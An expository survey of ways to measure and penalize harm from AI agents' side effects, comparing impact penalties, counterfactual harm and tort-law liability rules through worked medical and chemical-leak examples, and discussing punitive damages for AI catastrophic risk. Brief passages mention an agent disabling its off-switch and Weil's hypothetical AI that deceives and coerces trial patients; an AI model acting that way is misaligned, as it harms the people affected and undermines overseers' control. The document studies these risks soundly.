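Many agents now run on language models and act by calling tools, such as a mail program or a calendar. *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) reports that work on these agents' side effects has mostly consisted of tests before deployment and guards that block risky calls. The paper names the relative reachability penalty as an earlier approach to the same concern, but its own method includes no such penalty. Its system labels each tool by whether it computes something, reads data, makes a change that somebody can correct later, or does something irreversible. Sending an email is irreversible because the recipients will have read it. The agent must ask the user before any irreversible call.

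This is in effect a reachability test that people work out in advance for each tool and that applies before the act. It has the same flaw as the simplest reachability penalty, because deleting one message and deleting a thousand get the same label. It also depends on training. A small model that had never seen the labels learned to ask before using particular tools, but asked much less often when given unfamiliar ones.

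Overman and Bayati (2026) build more directly on attainable utility preservation in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*. They object that the original method requires $Q$-values for every auxiliary goal, gives no principled way to choose $\lambda$, and offers no guarantee about how often the agent will do harm. They keep the sum of absolute differences from a safe default but replace the $Q$-values with scores from other models that monitor the agent. They also raise $\lambda$ after each observed failure and lower it when things go well, which keeps the long-run failure rate near a target. This adjustment works only if someone notices failures soon after the act, so it would do little about a harm that takes twenty years to appear.

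## Penalizing expected harm against a counterfactual: two treatments with equal survival

Relative reachability and attainable utility both depend on what the agent could still do, so an agent can hurt someone badly and receive only a small penalty. In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) propose penalizing an agent for making a person worse off than she would otherwise have been. They explain the idea with two medical treatments.

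Half of the patients with a certain disease die without treatment. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, of whom half survive anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the remaining 20% through an unforeseeable allergic reaction. Either way, 80 patients in 100 survive, so an agent that considers only survival rates has no reason to prefer either treatment. Doctors systematically prefer treatment 1, according to the paper, because it never kills anyone, while treatment 2 kills some patients who would have recovered on their own.

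### Counting the patients each treatment harms

In the paper's model, three independent traits determine whether a patient survives. Half of all patients are robust and recover without treatment, 40% are resistant to treatment 1, and 20% are allergic to treatment 2. Robust patients survive on treatment 1 even if they are resistant to it, so treatment 1 harms nobody. Treatment 2 kills every allergic patient, and half of those patients are robust, so it harms 0.5 × 0.2, or 10%, of all patients. Another 10% die of the allergy but would have died of the disease without treatment.

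Counterfactual harm is the amount by which a person's outcome is worse than the one that would have followed a default action. If the person cares only about the outcome, the expected harm of action $a$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[h \mid a] = \mathbb{E}\left[\max\left(0,\; U(Y_{\bar a}) - U(Y_a)\right)\right]$$

Here $Y_a$ is the person's outcome if the agent takes action $a$, $Y_{\bar a}$ is her outcome under the default action $\bar a$, and $U$ measures how good an outcome is for her. Taking the maximum with 0 means that anyone who gains counts as 0 harm. If the default is no treatment, and survival has utility 1 and death has utility 0, the expected harm is 0 for treatment 1 and 0.1 for treatment 2.

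Expected benefit uses the same formula as expected harm, with the two utilities swapped. Treatment 1 saves 30% of patients and treatment 2 saves 40%. Richens and colleagues prove that benefit minus harm always equals the gain in expected utility over the default, which here is 0.3 for both treatments. An agent that maximizes expected utility is indifferent between them, because treatment 2 saves ten more patients in every hundred but also harms ten.

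A harm-averse agent maximizes expected utility minus expected harm weighted by $\lambda$, $\mathbb{E}[U \mid a] - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}[h \mid a]$. Treatment 1 scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores $0.8 - 0.1\lambda$, so the agent prefers treatment 1 for any positive $\lambda$. If only treatment 2 is available, an agent with $\lambda$ above 3 would leave patients untreated, which scores 0.5, and 50 in 100 would die instead of 20.

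The default action can be something other than doing nothing. Richens and colleagues discuss a woman who decides not to give a friend a set of golf clubs. She has not harmed him, because nobody expected the gift. But if she is a shop clerk and he has already paid for the clubs, the natural default is to hand them over, and keeping them harms him. Similarly, if guidelines require treatment 1, a doctor who does nothing harms the 30% of patients it would have saved. Richens and colleagues offer no method for choosing the default and leave the choice to whoever asks the question.

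### Harm aversion and risk aversion

Harm aversion differs from ordinary caution about risk. In another of the paper's examples, Alice has invested $80, and her return averages $100 with a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, cancel it and return the $80, or make a trade that adds $10 to whatever she would have earned.

An assistant that penalizes variance never makes the clever trade, even though the trade cannot leave Alice worse off. The trade does not remove the market's fluctuations, and the penalty counts them against the assistant. If the penalty is strong enough, the assistant cancels the investment. The penalty that led SafeLife agents to destroy yellow cells had the same flaw.

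A harm-averse assistant compares Alice's return with what she would have earned without its help, so it doesn't penalize the trade. But it makes the trade only if $\lambda$ is above about 12. Below that, it multiplies her investment by 20, which raises her average return to $2,000 but causes an expected harm of about $158.

### The dose experiment

Richens and colleagues tested their objective on doses of aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug. They used a model fitted to randomized trial data to predict how much a daily dose improves a patient's symptoms, and they measured harm against a dose of zero. With $\lambda = 0$ the best dose was 19.3 milligrams a day, and with $\lambda = 100$ it was 17.3. Near the best dose, the improvement levels off while the expected harm keeps rising. Lowering the dose enough to lose 0.2% of the improvement halves the expected harm, and losing 2% reduces it by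 90%.

A weight of 100 is less extreme than it sounds because the harm in this model is tiny. At 19.3 milligrams, the paper's formula and fitted values give an average improvement of about 10.4 points on the symptom scale and an expected harm of about 0.005 points. About 4 patients in 1,000 would do worse than with no drug. The paper calls the usual way of choosing doses "unnecessarily harmful", which is a strong phrase for an effect of that size.

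Symptoms vary for reasons unrelated to the drug. The calculation also assumes that this variation would be the same for a given patient at any dose, so it cancels out. If it would differ between doses, the expected harm is larger, and a trial that gives each patient one dose cannot show by how much.

### What a trial cannot show

The same difficulty affects the two treatments. Suppose researchers give treatment 2 to one large group of patients and nothing to another, and 80% of the first group and 50% of the second survive. To calculate the harm, the researchers would need to know how many patients would survive untreated but die with treatment 2. No patient can be in both groups, so nobody observes that number. If it is $h$ out of every 100, the table is as follows.

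| Of 100 patients | Would live with the drug | Would die with the drug | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would live untreated | $50 - h$ | $h$ | 50 |
| Would die untreated | $30 + h$ | $20 - h$ | 50 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The trial shows only the totals, which fit any $h$ from 0 to 20. If $h$ is 0, the drug harms nobody, as with treatment 1. If $h$ is 10, the figures match those of treatment 2. If $h$ is 20, everyone who dies on the drug would have lived without it. Autopsies would not determine $h$ either. They could show that all 20 deaths were allergic reactions, but $h$ is 10 only if allergic patients are as likely as other patients to be robust.

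The probability-of-causation formula avoids this problem by assuming that an exposure never prevents a cancer and causes only the extra ones. In a simulator, designers can avoid it by replaying the same random events with and without the agent's action, as in the example of the wind gusts and the vase. To make this comparison outside a simulator, an agent needs a causal model, which describes how each outcome comes about as well as how often it occurs.

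Richens and colleagues use the gap in the data to argue against any objective that depends only on actions and outcomes. Two hospitals could have identical survival figures for two drugs, even though the first drug harms more patients than the second in one hospital and fewer in the other. An objective based on survival figures ranks the drugs the same way in both hospitals, so in at least one of them it can lead the agent to choose a more harmful drug that is no more effective. Retraining the agent in that hospital does not help, because the survival figures are the same there.

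This argument is sound, but it also applies to a harm-averse agent that has learned only from survival figures, because that agent cannot tell which hospital it is in. The paper's main results assume that the agent knows the causal model. When it does not, Richens and colleagues propose calculating an upper limit on the harm. The two treatments have identical survival figures, so the upper limit is 20 in 100 for both, and an agent that used it would again be indifferent between them.

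More information about patients can narrow the range. If a blood test identified the robust patients, researchers could run a trial on them alone, and the drug would have harmed every patient who died on it. Without such a test, a treatment that is better on average can still harm many people. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes this point about agents that act repeatedly, and defines the harm rate at each step as the chance that a person does worse under the action that is better on average. An overseer might also want to know how much harm an AI system expects to cause, whether or not that expectation is correct. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) suggests that an observer can estimate this from the system's behavior.

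### A default utility instead of a default action

*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) defines harm differently. Under this definition, an action harms a person if it causes an outcome worse than both a default level of well-being and the outcome of some alternative. The default is a level, not an action, and it depends on the situation. An American waiter who gets no tip is harmed because he could expect one, while a waiter in a country without tipping is not.

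Beckers and colleagues also use a broader idea of cause. Suppose Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a cannonball would have killed him. On a simple comparison, the heart attack did him no harm, because he would have died either way. Beckers and colleagues instead hold fixed the fact that the cannonball did not kill him, and ask what would have happened without the heart attack. He would have lived, so on their account the heart attack harmed him.

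*Quantifying Harm* (2022), by the same three researchers, applies this account to the two treatments, taking a cure as the default level. It finds that treatment 1 harms 16% of patients and treatment 2 harms 20%. On treatment 1, 20% of patients die, and 80% of those would have lived on treatment 2, which gives 16%. On treatment 2, 20% die, and the drug causes all of those deaths.

The gap between the two figures is less robust than it looks. Of the 20% who die on treatment 2, four fifths (also 16% of all patients) would have lived on treatment 1. The remaining 4% would have died whatever the doctor did, and treatment 2 killed them before the disease could. So on this account, the whole difference between the treatments comes from patients whom nothing could have saved. Richens and colleagues base the difference on patients who would have recovered on their own, which is closer to the reason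 they give for the doctors' preference.

Beckers and colleagues object that the 2022 analysis compares each treatment only with no treatment, not with the other options, and that under this default a doctor who treats nobody harms nobody. On the same assumptions, their own method implies that withholding both treatments harms 46% of patients, because 50% die and 92% of those would have lived on at least one treatment. But the second objection is weaker against the full harm-averse objective, which also counts survival and leaves patients untreated only if $\lambda$ is above 3.

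They also object that the default action never counts as harmful. If guidelines require a drug and a patient has a rare, severe reaction to it, the doctor has plainly harmed her, yet comparing the drug with itself shows no harm. Richens and colleagues answer that the default is only a point of comparison, and that judging whether the drug was harmful requires comparing it with no drug. This is a fair answer, but it means someone has to choose the right comparison for each question.

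Richens and colleagues reply that the broader idea of cause blames people for harm they could not have prevented. A soldier is drowning, and his officer must decide whether to swim out to him. One enemy sniper will shoot the soldier if the officer tries, and another will shoot the soldier if the officer does not. The officer stays on the bank and the soldier dies. The broader idea allows us to hold fixed the fact that the first sniper did not fire. A rescue would then have succeeded, so the officer counts as having harmed the soldier. Most people would say that the soldier would have died either way. Richens and colleagues add that checking every alternative in this way becomes impractical in large models, a limit that Beckers and colleagues acknowledge but expect to matter little in practice.

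### Weighing probability against severity

Beckers and colleagues measure the harm of a single certain outcome as its shortfall from the default level or from the best alternative, whichever is lower. When the outcome is uncertain, Richens and colleagues multiply each possible harm by its probability and add up the results. Beckers and colleagues think this sometimes gives the wrong answer.

Beckers and colleagues give the example of a driverless car. At the speed limit, a trip has a one in a million chance of killing the driver, and at 80% of the limit the chance is half that. A quick, safe trip is worth 1, a slow, safe trip 0.9, and death −1,000,000. The average value is about 0 for the fast car and 0.4 for the slow one, so the slow car is better on average, and minimizing expected harm also favors it. Yet most people would buy the fast one. Beckers and colleagues explain this by weighting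 each probability before multiplying it by the harm. If people treat a one in two million chance as zero, the fast car causes no weighted harm and the slow car causes 0.1.

The weights can also go the other way. If five million people each drive to a pharmacy at a one-in-a-million risk of death, the harm seems small, but the same risk from a factory's poisonous gas seems terrible. Beckers and colleagues suggest that people discount a risk they know from experience and exaggerate one they have only read about.

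This is a plausible account of how people react but a doubtful basis for a penalty. A weight of zero leaves out real deaths, as a minimum size for risks does. Here it leaves out 5,000 extra deaths for every ten billion trips at the speed limit. The weights would probably help the woman with the well, but only because contaminated water frightens people, as gas does. Beckers and colleagues accept that policymakers will have to decide how far the weights should follow people's actual reactions.

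### Three treatments for tuberculosis

In *Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument*, Sawant and Stensrud (2025) object to comparing outcomes person by person at all. In their invented example, doctors can leave patients with latent tuberculosis untreated or give them strong or weak antibiotics. The table ranks the outcomes from 1 (worst) to 6 (best).

| Option | Worse outcome | Better outcome |
|---|---|---|
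| No treatment | Death within a year (1), for 1/6 of patients | Latent tuberculosis (4), for 5/6 |
| Strong antibiotics | Infection that resists strong antibiotics (2), for 1/2 | Cure with side effects (5), for 1/2 |
| Weak antibiotics | Infection that resists weak antibiotics (3), for 5/6 | Cure without side effects (6), for 1/6 |

Trials of these options would again give only ranges. Between half and two thirds of patients do better on strong antibiotics than on no treatment, and between half and two thirds do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones. A doctor who switches whenever a change helps at least as many patients as it harms would therefore move from no treatment to strong antibiotics and then to weak ones. But between two thirds and five sixths of patients do better on no treatment than on weak antibiotics, so by the same test the doctor's final choice is worse than no treatment.

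This is a serious problem for a rule that counts how many people do worse, but less so for the formula in the 2022 paper, which also measures how much worse off they are. For a fixed default, that formula gives every option a single score, so its ranking cannot be circular. In this example, though, the choice still depends on the default. With the ranks as utilities, all three options average 3.5, so benefit and harm are equal in every comparison. An agent with any positive harm aversion $\lambda$ would then keep whichever option was the default, because switching always harms someone. This follows from the formula, though Sawant and Stensrud do not discuss it.

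They would compare average utilities instead. This doesn't require guessing what would have happened to the same patient, and it always ranks the treatments consistently once somebody has assigned a value to each outcome. The ranking depends heavily on those values, though. If the six outcomes are worth 0, 3, 4, 5, 9 and 10, strong antibiotics are best, but another reasonable-looking set of values reverses the order.

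Comparing averages also makes the two treatments in the 2022 paper equally good. It amounts to setting $\lambda$ to zero, as Beckers and colleagues observe of a related dispute between statisticians. Doctors can defend that choice if they have only the survival figures, because every death then looks the same. It is harder to defend once they know that one drug kills through an allergy and the other never does, although they still have to estimate how many of the allergic patients would have lived.

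## One chemical exposure judged by every rule

In this invented example, a company leaks a solvent into the wells of 1,000 people, who drink the water for six years before anyone tests it. The leak raises each person's lifetime chance of one kind of cancer from 2% to 3%, and each cancer causes a loss of $1 million. The leak never prevents a cancer or merely brings forward one that would have occurred anyway. On average, 30 of the 1,000 people will get this cancer, and 20 of them would have got it without the leak, so the leak causes an average of ten cancers and $10 million of harm.

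### What courts would award

While everyone is healthy, a court that applies the present-injury rule awards nothing. A court that compensates for probable future disease also awards nothing, because a 3% chance is far below 50%. Once people fall ill, the probability that the exposure caused any one patient's cancer is one third. Unless the patients have evidence beyond the statistics, all 30 lose under the preponderance standard, and the company pays nothing for the ten cancers it caused.

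Proportional liability makes the company pay $10 million, either as $10,000 to each person at exposure or as a third of the loss to each patient later. The two totals are equal only on average, because chance affects how many people fall ill. The standard deviation is about 5 cases, so a company that paid at illness might owe $8 million or $12 million. Paying at exposure removes that uncertainty, but it requires a good estimate of the risk at the start, which nobody had for the residents of Legler. The court should also allow for interest, since at 3% a year, $10,000 due in twenty years is worth only about $5,500 today.

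Medical monitoring at $200 a year for 20 years costs $4,000 a person, or $4 million for the group. Discounted at the same 3%, that is about $3 million today. The company would owe this cost in Pennsylvania or West Virginia if doctors thought the tests necessary, and would owe nothing in New Hampshire.

Monitoring costs the same whatever the size of the risk. The tests would still cost $4 million if the leak had added 0.2 percentage points of risk instead of 1, causing two cancers and $2 million of harm, or if it had added ten points, causing 100 cancers. Because the tests catch background cancers as well as those from the leak, they are worth the money if they prevent the equivalent of four of the 30 cancers.

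### The same ten cancers with a lower background risk

In a second town, an identical leak raises the risk from 0.5% to 1.5%. Fifteen people fall ill, and five of them would have done so anyway, so the leak again causes ten cancers. But the probability of causation is two thirds, so all 15 patients win full damages and the company pays $15 million for $10 million of harm. It would still pay $10 million under proportional liability and $4 million for monitoring.

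When exposure adds one percentage point of risk, the probability of causation passes 50% only if the background risk is below 1%. If the background risk is just below 1%, nearly 20 people fall ill and the company pays nearly $20 million, though it caused only ten of the cancers. At 1% or above, it pays nothing. A company choosing between the two towns would therefore save $15 million by building its plant in the one whose residents already had the higher risk of this cancer. Their risk may be higher because an earlier company polluted the same aquifer.

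The rule can also let companies avoid liability when many of them contribute to the same harm. If one company raised the risk in the first town from 2% to 5%, every patient would win. If ten companies each added 0.3 points instead, each would be responsible for only 6% of a patient's risk, and none would pay unless a court made an exception, as the House of Lords did for employers who had exposed the same worker to asbestos.

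### What an AI agent would lose

Suppose an AI agent runs the plant and can stop the leak, but doing so would set back its task. Under attainable utility preservation, the designers could give the agent one auxiliary goal for each of the 1,000 people, worth 1 if that person never gets the cancer. If the agent cannot clean the water or treat anyone afterward, the leak lowers its expected value under each goal from 0.98 to 0.97. These changes add up to 10, which is about 1% of the total expected value of 980 after doing nothing. The percentage is almost the same in the second town. With the default weight of 0.67, the agent loses about 0.007 of reward.

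This result depends on whether the designers thought of the 1,000 people. If they added 9,000 goals with similar prospects, none affected by the leak, the fraction would fall to about 0.1%.

The penalty that Armstrong and Levinstein base on the largest difference in probability varies far more. Suppose first that the designers use one variable, the number of cases, and that one person's illness does not affect another's. The leak makes the most difference to the chance of exactly 19 cases:

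$$\binom{1000}{19}\left(0.02^{19} \times 0.98^{981} - 0.03^{19} \times 0.97^{981}\right) \approx 0.0896 - 0.0085 = 0.081$$

The first factor is the number of ways to choose 19 people out of 1,000. The chance of exactly 19 cases is about 9% without the leak and below 1% with it, so the penalty $R$ is 0.081.

If each person's health is a separate variable, the penalty compares complete lists of who is ill and who is not. The most likely list, with or without the leak, is the one where everybody stays healthy. Its probability is $0.98^{1000}$, or 1.7 in a billion, without the leak, and about 6 in 100 trillion with it. The leak therefore cannot change any list's probability by more than 1.7 in a billion. About $7 \times 10^{39}$ lists have exactly 19 people ill. The first version adds up the probabilities of these lists before comparing, while the second compares them one at a time.

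Half the sum of the differences, by contrast, is about 0.69 for either choice of variables. This is because the leak changes how many people fall ill but, for any given number of cases, doesn't affect which people they are. Relative reachability divides the same kind of sum by the number of states. If a state is a complete record of who got cancer, there are about $10^{301}$ states, so the penalty is practically zero.

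A large weight $\mu$ can correct for a small $R$ in one town, but the same weight would be wrong for the other. To charge the first leak its true cost of $10 million, $\mu$ would have to be about $123 million if the variable is the number of cases, and about $6 quadrillion if each person is a variable. In the second town, where the two versions of $R$ are 0.175 and 0.0067, those weights would charge about $22 million and $40 trillion for the same ten cancers.

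The agent's penalty hardly rises for worse leaks. If the leak raised the risk from 2% to 10%, it would cause 80 cancers, but $R$ computed by counting cases would rise only from 0.081 to 0.090. Armstrong and Levinstein recommend capping the task score so that no gain is big enough to justify a large impact. But this version of the penalty is also capped, because a difference between two probabilities cannot exceed 1, and the first ten victims bring the agent close to the largest penalty it can receive here.

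If the leak never prevents a cancer, a penalty on counterfactual harm equals $10 million times a weight the designers choose. Case counts alone cannot establish that the leak never prevents a cancer, and they are consistent with any harm from $10 million to $30 million.

| Rule | Risk raised from 2% to 3% | Risk raised from 0.5% to 1.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Damages for future disease only if probable | $0 | $0 |
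| Preponderance standard, after illness | $0 | $15 million |
| Proportional liability, at exposure or illness | $10 million | $10 million |
| Medical monitoring, where courts allow it | $4 million | $4 million |
| Attainable utility, average change per person | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Largest difference, number of cases | 0.081 | 0.175 |
| Largest difference, each person separately | 0.0000000017 | 0.0067 |
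| Counterfactual harm, if the leak prevents no cancers | $10 million | $10 million |

### Choosing the event and the period

The largest-difference penalty changed because the designers described the same outcome in two ways. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) raises a similar problem about the European Union's main law on AI. The Act regulates riskier AI systems more strictly, and defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm. But a probability depends on which event it describes. A forecast of a 40% chance of rain could mean that it rains at some point on 40% of such days, or that it rains for 40% of today, in which case it will almost certainly rain before evening.

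The chance that the leak causes cancer depends on whether we count one glass of water, one person or all 1,000 people. The leak adds one percentage point to each person's lifetime risk. Suppose that each person drank eight glasses of the water a day for six years, and that every glass added equally to the risk. That is 17,520 glasses, so one glass adds a chance of cancer of about one in 1.75 million. The chance that the leak gives at least one of the 1,000 people cancer is above 99.99%. Likewise, the chance that one conversation with an AI system causes harm may be tiny, even though the chance that at least one conversation causes harm during the year is high.

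Proportional liability gives the same answer whichever event a court picks, because the small risks add up to ten cancers. The choice of event matters when a rule has a threshold. A regulator who ignored every event with a risk below one in a million would ignore each glass, and therefore the whole leak.

Gasiola and colleagues read the Act as putting severity first, rather than simply multiplying it by probability, which could make a very severe but unlikely harm count as minimal. For example, the Act bans police from using live facial recognition in public places, with some exceptions, regardless of how likely harm is in each case. Regulators would then estimate probabilities mainly for systems whose possible harms are severe enough. That makes sense when probabilities are hard to measure, but it would not help with the leak, where the harm is severe and the question is how much of it there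 is.

Gasiola and colleagues also warn of "risk hacking", in which a company picks the interpretation of probability that suits it. The Act lets companies make some of these assessments themselves, so a company that treats probability as an observed frequency could collect little data, find no cases of harm and report a probability of zero. They recommend estimating the probability under several interpretations, which would at least show how much the result depends on the one chosen.

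A legislature can also define in advance which events count and over what period. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) summarizes a model bill that would make developers of the most powerful AI models liable for catastrophes without proof of fault. The bill defines a catastrophe as at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage or a significant disruption of critical infrastructure, "per event or over any 12-month period". A model that killed nine people a month would reach the death threshold within a year, but one that caused 1,000 deaths spread evenly over 20 years would not, because that is only 50 a year. A one-year period works for a cyberattack but is too short for harm that emerges over many years, as latent disease does.

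### What makes a risk count

Krakovna and colleagues write the penalties on lost options in one general form:

$$d = \sum_x w_x \, f\left(V_x(s') - V_x(s)\right)$$

$x$ ranges over the things that have value, such as goals or reachable states. $V_x(s')$ is the value of $x$ in the baseline, and $V_x(s)$ is its value in the actual state. The function $f$ determines which differences count, and $w_x$ is the weight of each. Proportional liability at exposure also fits this form, though this is an inference, not their claim. In that case, $x$ is each of the 1,000 people and $V_x$ is that person's chance of avoiding the cancer. If $f$ keeps only losses and each weight is $1 million, the sum is $10 million.

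The preponderance standard does not fit the form because it depends on the ratio of two risks, not their difference. That is why only this rule went from paying nothing to overpaying when the background risk fell. Impact penalties have no threshold. They penalize every difference, and the agent goes ahead if its task is worth more than the penalty. Each loss under the attainable-utility goals is small, but 1,000 of them add up, whereas a threshold applied to each person separately excludes them all.

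The function $f$ also determines whether a benefit to one person can cancel a risk to another. Suppose the company installs a filter in a third town of 1,000 people and cuts their risk from 3% to 2%, so that the leak and the filter together leave the expected number of cancers unchanged. A court would still make the company pay for the harm to the first town, because helping other people does not reduce what it owes those it injured. Attainable utility preservation would penalize both changes, because it counts gains as well as losses. A penalty based only on the total number of expected cases in the two towns would be zero, so an agent could raise the risk in one town if it lowered the risk equally in the other. An agent averse to counterfactual harm would not do this, because ten people would fall ill who would otherwise have stayed well.

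Tort law seems to handle this case best, because it gives the company no reason to avoid installing the filter but still makes it pay the people it endangered. The AI penalties could do the same if they counted only each person's losses, but the agent would then face no penalty for disabling its off-switch, which is why Turner's group counted both gains and losses. The penalties could instead count losses to people and gains in the agent's own power, but designers would then need a way to tell the two apart.

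Even in tort law, it is not obvious whose interest the weights represent. American regulators value a death at around $10 million, so ten fatal cancers would be a loss of about $100 million. Courts usually award less, largely because damages for a death do not include what the life was worth to the person who died, as Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, explains in the podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (AXRP, 2024).

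The total can also depend on when damages or penalties are imposed. If the company in the second town paid $10,000 to each person at exposure and then full damages to each patient, it would pay $25 million for $10 million of harm, unless the court deducted the first payment from the second. An agent can similarly be penalized more than once for the same leak if its baseline runs from the start of its task. The world with the leak differs from that baseline for years, so a penalty of 0.01 in each of 20 years adds up to 0.2. With the stepwise baseline and inaction rollouts, the agent is penalized once, though the discount shrinks the penalty for a disease that appears late.

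The designer also has to choose the overall weight on the penalty. Krakovna and colleagues say the penalty should be large enough to stop an agent from walking through a vase to save a few seconds, but small enough to let it break eggs to make an omelette. That works when the designer already knows which breakages are acceptable. For the leak, the weight determines how much the task must be worth before ten cancers are acceptable, and the designer may work for the company that profits from the task. In a tort case, a jury with no stake in the plant values the loss, but only after the decision to run the plant.

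### Charging AI developers for risks they could never pay for

If the leak could have killed a million people, no rule that waits for illness would have made the company careful enough, because it would have gone bankrupt long before it had paid for the deaths. Weil thinks most of the expected harm from advanced AI is of this kind. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, he proposes charging developers for such harm before it happens, through punitive damages, which are money a defendant pays on top of the claimant's actual loss. In the podcast interview, he says liability insurance now tends to stop at around $10 billion, and he would treat larger harms as uninsurable until a developer proved it could buy more cover.

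A claim would begin with a smaller harm. In Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, an AI system runs a clinical trial for a risky drug, has trouble recruiting patients honestly and resorts to deceiving and coercing them. Some are hurt and sue. The system has shown that its goals differ from its designers' goals, and a more capable one might have shown it in a catastrophe. The court would therefore add a share of that wider risk to each patient's damages:

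$$S = N \times \frac{C_P}{C_T} \times \frac{E_P}{E_A}$$

$S$ is the patient's punitive award and $N$ the total expected harm from the uninsurable risks. $C_P$ is the patient's own loss and $C_T$ the total expected harm for which people could actually collect damages. The elasticity $E_P$ measures how much precautions against the patient's injury also reduce the catastrophic risk. It is 1 if precautions that halve the expected injury also halve that risk, and 0.2 if they cut it by only a tenth. $E_A$ is the average elasticity over all such injuries.

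Suppose that releasing the system created a one in 10,000 chance of killing a million people. At $10 million a life, $N$ is $1 billion. If ten patients each lost $2 million and their injuries are equally relevant, each receives a tenth of $N$, or $100 million, in punitive damages. The developer can reduce the $1 billion total by making the catastrophe less likely or by preventing all ten injuries, but not by preventing only some of them.

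This arithmetic assumes that the smaller harm was certain to happen. If it had only a 10% chance, the developer's expected cost from a $1 billion award is $100 million, a tenth of what it should be. Weil's definition of $C_T$ as *expected* harm corrects for this, because $C_T$ is then $2 million instead of $20 million and every award is ten times as large. But he also suggests that courts could estimate $C_T$ from the harm the system has actually done, which would remove the correction. With the correction, the ten patients would receive $10 billion in all, which is the most that insurers tend to cover. If the smaller harm were even less likely, the punitive damages would have to be larger still, and they would become impossible to collect sooner.

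Weil accepts that his plan would not work well if companies expected few warnings. In the discussion below his *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he also admits that a company might eliminate the small incidents without doing much to prevent the catastrophe. He relies on the elasticity to prevent that, so a jury would have to judge how much a remedy for the small incidents would also have helped prevent the catastrophe.

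Juries would also have to estimate $N$. Weil wants experts to test whether a model could cause each kind of catastrophe and how likely that is, then add up the results. They should judge the risk from what the developer knew or should have known when it trained or released the model, not from what happened later. That is the right date for a charge meant to influence the developer's decision. A later date would also be a problem because once people have withdrawn the system, the catastrophe can no longer happen and its probability is close to zero. Weil thinks rough estimates would be enough if juries did not consistently err in one direction.

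American courts would have to change the law to adopt the formula. They award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and Weil knows of no precedent for basing them on a harm that never happened. The U.S. Supreme Court has also said that few awards of ten or more times the claimant's loss will be constitutional, and the ratio in the example is 50 to one. Weil therefore thinks legislatures are more likely than courts to adopt the formula.

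The plan borrows from both sides of the dispute over increased risk. Nobody can sue until somebody is hurt, as under the present-injury rule, but the damages depend on a risk to other people. In the example, a patient with a $2 million loss receives $102 million, and the people who might have died receive nothing. That windfall is larger than the one that troubled judges in exposure cases. But it does not weaken the developer's incentive, and a legislature could send most of the money to a public fund.

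A similar charge could apply to the leak, although Weil designed his for catastrophes. Suppose the solvent also burned 20 people's skin at once and each lost $50,000. No later suit in the first town would make the company pay for the ten cancers, so a court could treat them as $N$ and add $500,000 to each award. The company would then pay for the harm it caused, but the money for the cancers would go to the people with burns.

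In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ketan Ramakrishnan disagrees with Weil's case for strict liability (liability without proof of carelessness). He argues that a court can already find a developer negligent for releasing a model that nobody knew how to make safe. His other objection is about companies that could not pay damages. He imagines a developer with $5 billion in assets that could take three levels of precaution with a model capable of doing $200 billion of damage. The table adds the expected losses calculated from his figures.

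| Precautions | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Expected harm to everyone | Developer's expected loss under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $50 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $25 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $5 million |

The developer can lose no more than its $5 billion, so it chooses the basic precautions, which have a total expected cost to it of $60 million. The comprehensive precautions are by far the best for society, with a total expected cost of $400 million, compared with about $2 billion for the basic ones. The Future of Life Institute's bill would not fix this, because it also imposes liability only after a catastrophe. Ramakrishnan thinks negligence does better, since a developer that takes more care has a better chance of paying nothing. That depends on a jury excusing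 a careful company after a $200 billion disaster. He also thinks the prospect of any lawsuit discourages developers from looking for dangers, which matters for Weil's formula because $N$ depends partly on what the developer knew.

An insurance premium would make the developer pay for the risk without waiting for a smaller harm to occur. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) notes that private insurers cannot cover existential risks, and mentions a proposal for the government to act as insurer of last resort and charge premiums that reflect the risk. If the premium equaled the expected harm in the table, the developer would pay $2 billion with basic precautions and $200 million with comprehensive ones, and would choose comprehensive precautions. But the government would need to distinguish a 1% chance from a 0.1% chance of an event that has never happened.
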